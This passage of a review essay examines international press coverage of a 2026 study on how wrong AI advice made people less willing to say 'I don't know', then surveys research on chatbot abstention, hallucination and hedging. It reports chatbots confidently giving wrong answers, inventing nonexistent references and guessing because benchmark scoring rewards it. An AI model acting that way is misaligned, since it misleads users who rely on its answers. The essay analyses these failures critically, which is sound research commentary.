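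The fullest of these reports is Gábor Hajdú's Hungarian article *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, published by PCWPlus.hu on 22 July. Hajdú gives the number of experiments and participants, explains the payment rule and says that the study has not yet been peer reviewed. He correctly attributes the fall from 44% to 3% to a single experiment. He reports the confidence ratings as points on a 100-point scale and correctly gives their ratio as two and a half. He also covers Study 4, which The Next Web leaves out, so he probably read the preprint.

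Hajdú also reports the limits that the researchers name, including that they did not test an AI that is usually right. The article mistakenly puts the confidence ratings beside accuracy figures pooled from three experiments, although only one of them measured confidence.

ProPakistani ran the harshest headline, *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. The "3x" comes from the share of right answers, which fell to about a third of its previous level. In the groups with no money at stake, the share of questions that people failed to get right, including those they declined, rose by about a quarter, from 72.5% to 90.8%. "Stupid" is also inaccurate, because an intelligent person wouldn't know a detail such as the color of a turtle in a film they had never seen.

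The article is better than its headline. It gives the number of participants, explains why the researchers wanted a model that was usually wrong, and says that confidence "more than doubled". But it says that some people "changed their answers" after asking the AI, although participants answered each question only once. It also misreports the Wharton research. It applies the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice to all 1,372 participants, but those rates come from one experiment with 359 people.

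### Italian coverage

The study was of obvious interest in Italy, where two of its three authors work. On 20 July ANSA, the country's main news agency, sent out a dispatch from Milan. Its opening sentence, which appears in *Intelligenza artificiale e l’inganno della perfezione* (2026) on the Italian news aggregator Zazoom Social News, blames the "systematic" use of AI for altering how people judge and communicate what they know. In the study, however, the effect appeared without systematic use, within six questions, among people whom the researchers had assigned to AI at random.

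The same aggregator carries a story in which Orizzonte Scuola, a news site for schools, asks how often we have the courage to admit in an exam that we don't know an answer. Exams are a poor comparison, though. If wrong answers lose no marks, a student should always guess, so writing "I don't know" is more a tactical mistake than a sign of good judgment.

Zazoom Social News' *Uno studio italiano rivela come l’IA ci renda meno propensi a dire* (2026) summarizes an article by another site, Pantareinews, which presents the research as "an Italian study" of "hundreds" of people. Each experiment had hundreds of participants, but the total was 3,132. Two of the three universities are Italian, and the text also mentions the third, which is French.

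The label could still mislead readers about the participants, who all lived in the United States from the second experiment on. Two of the six films have Italian directors, and an Italian is much more likely than an American to have seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* and to remember Monica's car. Italian participants might have found the same questions easier. Without AI, they might have declined to answer less often and given more right answers, which bad advice could then have displaced.

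### Romania and Greece

At the end of July, coverage moved from news reports to opinion pieces. On 29 July the Romanian news site HotNews published *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* (Dumitrescu, 2026). According to the headline, chatbots "no longer let us" say "I don't know", although the study's participants could always do so. The introduction is more careful and says only that the study "suggests" an effect.

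HuffPost Greece returned to the study on 13 September in *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI;* (Orfanidou, 2026), which discusses it alongside other research, including a finding that people think of AI as more certain than a human. This could help explain the July result, because the same false answer about a pirate ship might make people more confident when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. The July study can't test this, because nobody in it received advice from a human.

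The Greek article also reports that AI shifts people's effort from solving problems to checking and supervising the result. This is hard to reconcile with the film experiments, since participants who followed most of the bad advice can't have done much effective checking. The two findings may describe different situations, because people at work have more reason to check than people answering film trivia for a small fee.

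The table compares the articles that people wrote, with the headlines in English. A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

| Outlet | Country | Date in 2026 | Headline | Wrong by design? | Awaiting peer review? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedUSERS | Argentina | 20 July | "With AIs it is harder to say 'I don't know'" | yes | no, but links to the preprint | companies' interests |
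| Hi-News.ru | Russia | 20 July | "AI gives a quick answer but takes one important habit from us" | yes | no | signs of a "syndrome" |
| ANSA, via Zazoom Social News | Italy | 20 July | "Artificial intelligence reduces the ability to say 'I don't know'" | – | – | "systematic" use |
| Orizzonte Scuola, via Zazoom Social News | Italy | 20 July | "Artificial intelligence and the deception of perfection" | – | – | exams |
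| Pantareinews, via Zazoom Social News | Italy | 20 July | "Italian study reveals how AI makes us less likely to say 'I don't know'" | yes | – | the "Italian" label |
| RT en Español | Russia | 21 July | "The trap of trusting AI's answers" | yes | no | job losses |
| PCWPlus.hu | Hungary | 22 July | "Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate" | yes | yes | the study's limits |
| Dumitrescu, HotNews | Romania | 29 July | "AI chatbots have a dangerous effect that we don't even notice" | – | – | opinion |
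| Orfanidou, HuffPost Greece | Greece | 13 September | "How hard is it to simply say 'I don't know' in the age of AI?" | – | – | other studies |
| ProPakistani | Pakistan | undated | "AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident" | yes | no | figures from Wharton |

### A summary by an AI model

On the evening of 20 July, the Chinese technology site DoNews published a one-paragraph account of the study, *研究发现AI建议削弱人类承认“我不知道”的能力*. According to a notice underneath, an AI model automatically generated the text, which is for reference only.

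The summary gets the main percentages right, including the small changes when money was at stake. Its clearest mistake is to say that the researchers used "Step 3.5 Flash and other models" to answer the film questions, when all the advice came from Step 3.5 Flash. It also says that the AI "often" made mistakes, which is too weak for advice that was right at most 11% of the time, and it doesn't mention that the researchers had arranged for the advice to be so inaccurate. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that several AI models were unreliable about films.

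HuffPost Greece makes a similar mistake in the AI-generated list of key points above its article. Orfanidou writes that "a new study" found people less willing to say "I don't know", but the list attributes this finding to "recent studies". In both cases, an automated summary turned one study into several. HuffPost Greece does warn that such summaries may contain inaccuracies and advises people to read the whole article.

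### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI and groups those about the same event into one entry. The monitor calls an event an "incident" if it has already caused harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. An AI system wrote the 19 July entry on the study, including the reasons for its classification.

According to the AI system's explanation, participants relied too much on AI-generated outputs, which diminished their critical thinking. The system classified this as "a direct harm to human cognitive health" and therefore an incident. It listed the harm as psychological, the people affected as consumers and the industry as education and training.

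Several of these labels don't fit. The participants were not consumers, because the researchers paid them to take part, and the experiments had nothing to do with schools. In four of the five experiments, no AI system was running while people answered, since the researchers showed them saved replies. The harm is also doubtful, because participants made mistakes while bad advice was in front of them, and nobody tested whether they thought less critically afterwards.

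The larger problem is that the researchers created the situation to study it. If volunteers drink alcohol in a laboratory and then crash in a driving simulator, the crash is good evidence about drunk driving, but nobody would add it to the road accident statistics. Similarly, the July study gives some reason to expect harm when people receive bad AI advice about things that matter. "Hazard" would therefore have been a better label, although a research paper isn't really an event.

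An AI's output did leave real people with false beliefs, but if that were enough to count as harm to health, every false answer that a chatbot user believed would be an incident, and there would be far too many to monitor. The label would also mislead anyone who counts entries to find out whether AI is causing more harm, because they would count this study as a case and their total would rise as researchers published more experiments. The summary adds to the confusion by mentioning "the AI's flawed advice" without saying that the researchers had chosen questions to produce it.

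### What survived translation

Outlets in different countries repeated the study's percentages more consistently than any other detail. Identical figures for refusals, accuracy and confidence appear in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and PCWPlus.hu gives the same results in Hungarian. Most of these outlets repeat a single selection of results, probably the one made by The Next Web, which RT en Español and Hi-News.ru both cite, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

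RedUSERS, RT en Español, PCWPlus.hu and ProPakistani also repeat The Next Web's main mistake. They say that AI models in general tend to fail on such questions, although ChatGPT and Gemini each got five of the six right. Hi-News.ru avoids this mistake by saying that the researchers picked a weak model.

Most accounts left out the number of questions. PCWPlus.hu reports that there were six, but RedUSERS, Hi-News.ru, RT en Español, ProPakistani and DoNews give no number. The omission matters most in ProPakistani's article, which does give the number of participants. A sample of 3,132 people is firm evidence of how people answer the six questions in the study, but adding participants can't show whether other questions would give the same result.

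A change in a single word may have misled readers more. The title of Marcoccia and colleagues' paper refers to people's "willingness" to say "I don't know". RT en Español and Pantareinews kept this sense, but ANSA and DoNews wrote in their headlines that AI reduces people's *ability* to say it, and Orizzonte Scuola wrote in its headline that AI takes away their courage. Capraro may have encouraged the change by speaking to the press about the "capacity" to say "I don't know". The paper concludes that AI affected willingness, not capacity. Readers who had heard only about a lost ability would be surprised that ten cents a question restored some of people's accuracy.

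## Do chatbots rarely say "I don't know"?

Many chatbots rarely decline a factual question, even when they are likely to be wrong, but some now decline often, and the differences between models are very large. Some of the coverage explained the July result by making stronger claims about chatbots than the evidence supports. The Next Web ended its article by claiming that AI products are "designed to answer, never to say 'I don't know'", and that their users are learning to do the same. In Tom's Guide, Caswell wrote that ChatGPT "never sounds unsure".

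In the July study, Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people declined to answer, not how often chatbots did. In their introduction they call language models "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty", but they support this with two news articles, one in *Nature* in 2024 and one in *Science* in 2025. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* covers the research behind the *Nature* article. In that research, newer chatbots were right more often than older ones, but they also gave more wrong answers where they could have said "I don't know". "They are answering almost everything these days", the researcher José Hernández-Orallo told *Nature* in 2024, describing the models of that time.

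A language model can produce "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence, so the paper's point that a model always has to produce some output also doesn't settle whether chatbots rarely say it.

Caswell qualifies her claim in the next sentence, noting that ChatGPT does use phrases like "I believe" and "it's likely", but she maintains that the reply as a whole is still convincing. In *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with an 'unhinged recipe'*, she praises Claude for acknowledging uncertainty and asking for clarification before it wrote anything.

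### What three leading chatbots did with the film questions

The researchers tried the film questions on ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9 July 2026, and all three got most of them right, according to the supplement to the July paper. This small check contradicts press reports that AI models typically fail on such questions.

The five misses among the chatbots' 18 replies matter more for the claim about "I don't know". Three were about Monica's car, and none of the chatbots admitted being unsure. ChatGPT said she rides a scooter. Gemini said she has no car of her own and takes the bus. Claude cited an online database of film cars and named a 2016 Toyota Auris. Claude also said the turtle in *Momo* is purple, when it is green and brown.

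Claude's other miss was the question about the animal on the bow of the pirate ship. It replied that there is no single animal, because the artist Albert Uderzo changed the figurehead from album to album, and it offered to look up a particular album or film. This is the only one of the 18 replies that declines to answer, and it may be the most careful reply to that question. The answer key accepts a monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird, which suggests that the animal is hard to identify. Claude's reply still scores zero under the key, the same as a confident answer of "wolf".

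ChatGPT hedged a little, writing that the figurehead is "typically" a sea monster, that the turtle is "generally" green and that Monica is "most often associated with" a scooter. The first two answers were right and the third was wrong, so the hedges would not have helped a reader decide which answer to doubt.

### Why models guess

ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each made up a different answer when asked what "PGGB" stands for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to ask why a model doesn't just say that it doesn't know. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They attribute the made-up answers to how models first learn and how developers test them.

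A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It learns patterns well, such as spelling, and also facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries. A fact that appears only once gives it little to learn from. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that a model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The film questions fit this account well, because Marcoccia and colleagues looked for details too minor to appear much in online text.

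The proof applies to a model that has completed only this first stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" about birthdays and film cars, but Kalai and colleagues say the way developers score models discourages this. Most popular tests mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If it declines, it scores 0. If it guesses, it scores 0.2 points on average. However unsure the model is, guessing never scores worse than declining. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs a point. The guess then earns

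0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model should decline. This is the July study's payment rule in another currency, with the same 50% threshold. The formula used earlier for chest pain gives higher thresholds for larger penalties: 75% if a wrong answer costs 3 points, and 90% if it costs 9.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results show how much the scoring matters. The first three rows of the table are percentages, and the last row is calculated from them.

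| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Points per 100 questions, if a wrong answer costs one point | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would score higher overall if graders deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer.

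The Next Web's word "designed" is therefore misleading, at least for OpenAI. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They describe guessing as a side effect of what developers measure. This somewhat understates the companies' responsibility, because they choose which scores to advertise. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3, where accuracy on SimpleQA was a headline figure.

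The paper shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it does not test whether a model trained under different scoring would guess less.

### Two refusals in 250 health answers

The most striking figure in support of the claim is that chatbots refused to answer only twice in 250 responses in an audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Examiners in the same audit rated a fifth of the chatbots' health answers "highly problematic". According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Both refusals came from Meta AI. The chatbots answered confidently throughout and added few caveats.

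Two refusals in 250 is less than 1%, but refusing to answer is different from admitting ignorance. Meta AI refused questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, quite possibly because the subjects are dangerous. Many of the other questions had well-established answers, so "I don't know" would have been a poor reply.

The audit's test of references is better evidence. Eickhoff (2026) reports in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* that the researchers asked for ten scientific references on 25 occasions and never got a fully accurate list. Some of the papers did not exist. A chatbot that could find only six real papers could have listed only those six.

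Eickhoff, who works on medical data science at the University of Tübingen, also cautions that the researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots toward misleading answers and used the free versions from early 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about breathing problems were clinically acceptable, as were 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. More accurate chatbots need to admit ignorance less often, but these results don't show that they do so when they should.

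### How often models decline when they don't know

A fair test of the claim has to count how often a model declines questions it cannot answer. The *Nature* paper makes this possible for four leading models of late 2025. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA without mentioning how they would score the answers. They report each model's accuracy and its score when a wrong answer subtracts a point. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, and the share left after counting right and wrong answers is the share the model declined. The last three columns of the table show the results in percent. Because the published scores are rounded, the percentages for declined questions could be off by a point or two.

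| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 52 |

The press claim is close to the truth for the first three models. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't have the right answer, it responded that it didn't know about once in 30 times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so about half the time, though it would rank last of the four on accuracy alone.

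Birchtree, the blogger who objected to the July study's choice of questions, argues that models "do acknowledge when they don't know things more than they used to". The change from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini supports this, but OpenAI's later models have not moved steadily in that direction. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. According to Live in the Future, it also had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, which means that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly 90% of the time instead of declining. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on a little under 40% of all the questions and declined about 5%.

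Live in the Future calls this outcome "structurally inevitable" and credits the idea to the *Nature* paper. But OpenAI says in its own summary of the research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining questions that have no answer in a benchmark called AbstentionBench, though one might expect more reasoning to help them notice when they are stuck. *PhantomBench* (2026), a later test built on concepts that don't exist, much like Caswell's greeting cards made of cockroaches, cites this result.

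The newest comparison of leading models is *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions, each based on a finding from a published Arctic study, and put them to eight models, all set to reason at length. Every question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In one version of the questions, one of the four answers was right. In the other, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so only the fifth option was correct.

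When a right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the three Claude models on 36% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. The lowest and highest rates both came from one company's models, so a claim that "AI products never" abstain can't be true of all of them.

Wilcox and colleagues call abstaining in this version "false abstention" because the right answer was among the options. The term is a little unfair. If a model has no information about what one paper found on one stretch of Arctic coast, "I abstain" is an honest reply even when the right answer is listed.

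When the researchers took the right answer away, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra still picked a wrong answer at least 89% of the time. A small rise is partly what one should expect, since a model that never knew the answer can't notice that it is missing. But ChatGPT Astra's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. From its overall score, it seems to have chosen the right answer on about 34% of questions when it could. If it had known all of those answers, it should have noticed their absence and abstained 34 points more often. It abstained 11 points more often. (The 34% and the 89% are estimates from the published figures. Some of the 34% may have been lucky guesses.)

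A multiple-choice test with an option to abstain also makes it easier for a model to admit ignorance than an ordinary chat, where it has to produce "I don't know" unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what models write without that option. They put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, they replaced Geronimo's name with "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led.

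The models answered 98.3% of the full questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. They hardly ever declined a clearly worded question, then, even when it was too hard for them. When key information was missing, they asked for it or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly answered as if the question were complete, and only 5.7% of their answers to these incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

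The models tested were not the leading ones. The researchers ran them with little or no reasoning and told them to be concise, which may have discouraged questions and caveats.

Sadi and colleagues also had the scoring problem. Their two raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for the missing information, although the study's rules counted such replies as abstentions. The team had to relabel 247 of them. The raters had agreed almost perfectly, so the usual check for careless marking did not reveal the mistake.

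### Would hedging help?

A chatbot can give its best guess and say it is unsure, rather than giving a flat answer or refusing. People seem to respond sensibly to this, at least in experiments.

UC Irvine (2025) describes online experiments by Mark Steyvers and others, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People read a language model's answers and judged how likely each was to be right. With the model's normal wording, they overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

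In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which may have been due to chance.

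Nearly all the recorded advice in the July study was stated flatly, for example that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500. A follow-up could show half the participants the same replies with "I'm not sure, but" in front. If "I don't know" became a common answer again in that group, the tone of the advice would be a large part of the problem. Otherwise, seeing any answer at all would be enough to stop people from saying they don't know, and chatbots that hedge more would change little.

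Hedges help readers only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and others could match the wording to the model's certainty because they had access to its probabilities, but a reader has only the hedges that the model produces by itself. In the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, those hedges were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. By a rough calculation from these figures, a reader who discarded every hedged answer would lose about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

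Chatbots may rarely say "I don't know" partly because they are bad at judging how likely they are to be right. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports on a study in which researchers asked chatbots about things they could not look up, such as future Oscar winners or what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show. The chatbots were too confident on these questions. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London, by contrast, would have searched the web and been rightly sure of the answer.

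Hedging can also mislead. The *BMJ Open* audit found few caveats, but according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*, it also found "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims. For example, it is wrong to tell someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism that "the evidence is mixed", even though the answer sounds modest. And if a chatbot adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, its users learn to ignore the phrase.

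Refusing too often has a more obvious cost, because some of the withheld answers would have been right. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of making models more careful. The model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and its right ones from 71% to 61%. (The shares of wrong answers again come from subtracting one published score from another.)

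With GPT-5, losing some right answers to avoid mistakes is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini 3 Pro loses more right answers for each mistake it avoids, so a wrong answer would have to do about half as much harm as a right one does good. A guess that is probably wrong may still be worth having for someone settling a bet about a turtle, but not for someone checking whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot usually can't determine from the question how much harm a mistake would do.

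Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. When they told the models that a wrong answer would cancel out a right one, all four scored better than when they weren't told, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But when the rules required a model to be 75% or 90% sure before answering, all four scored below zero. Like the July participants who played for money, the models would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.
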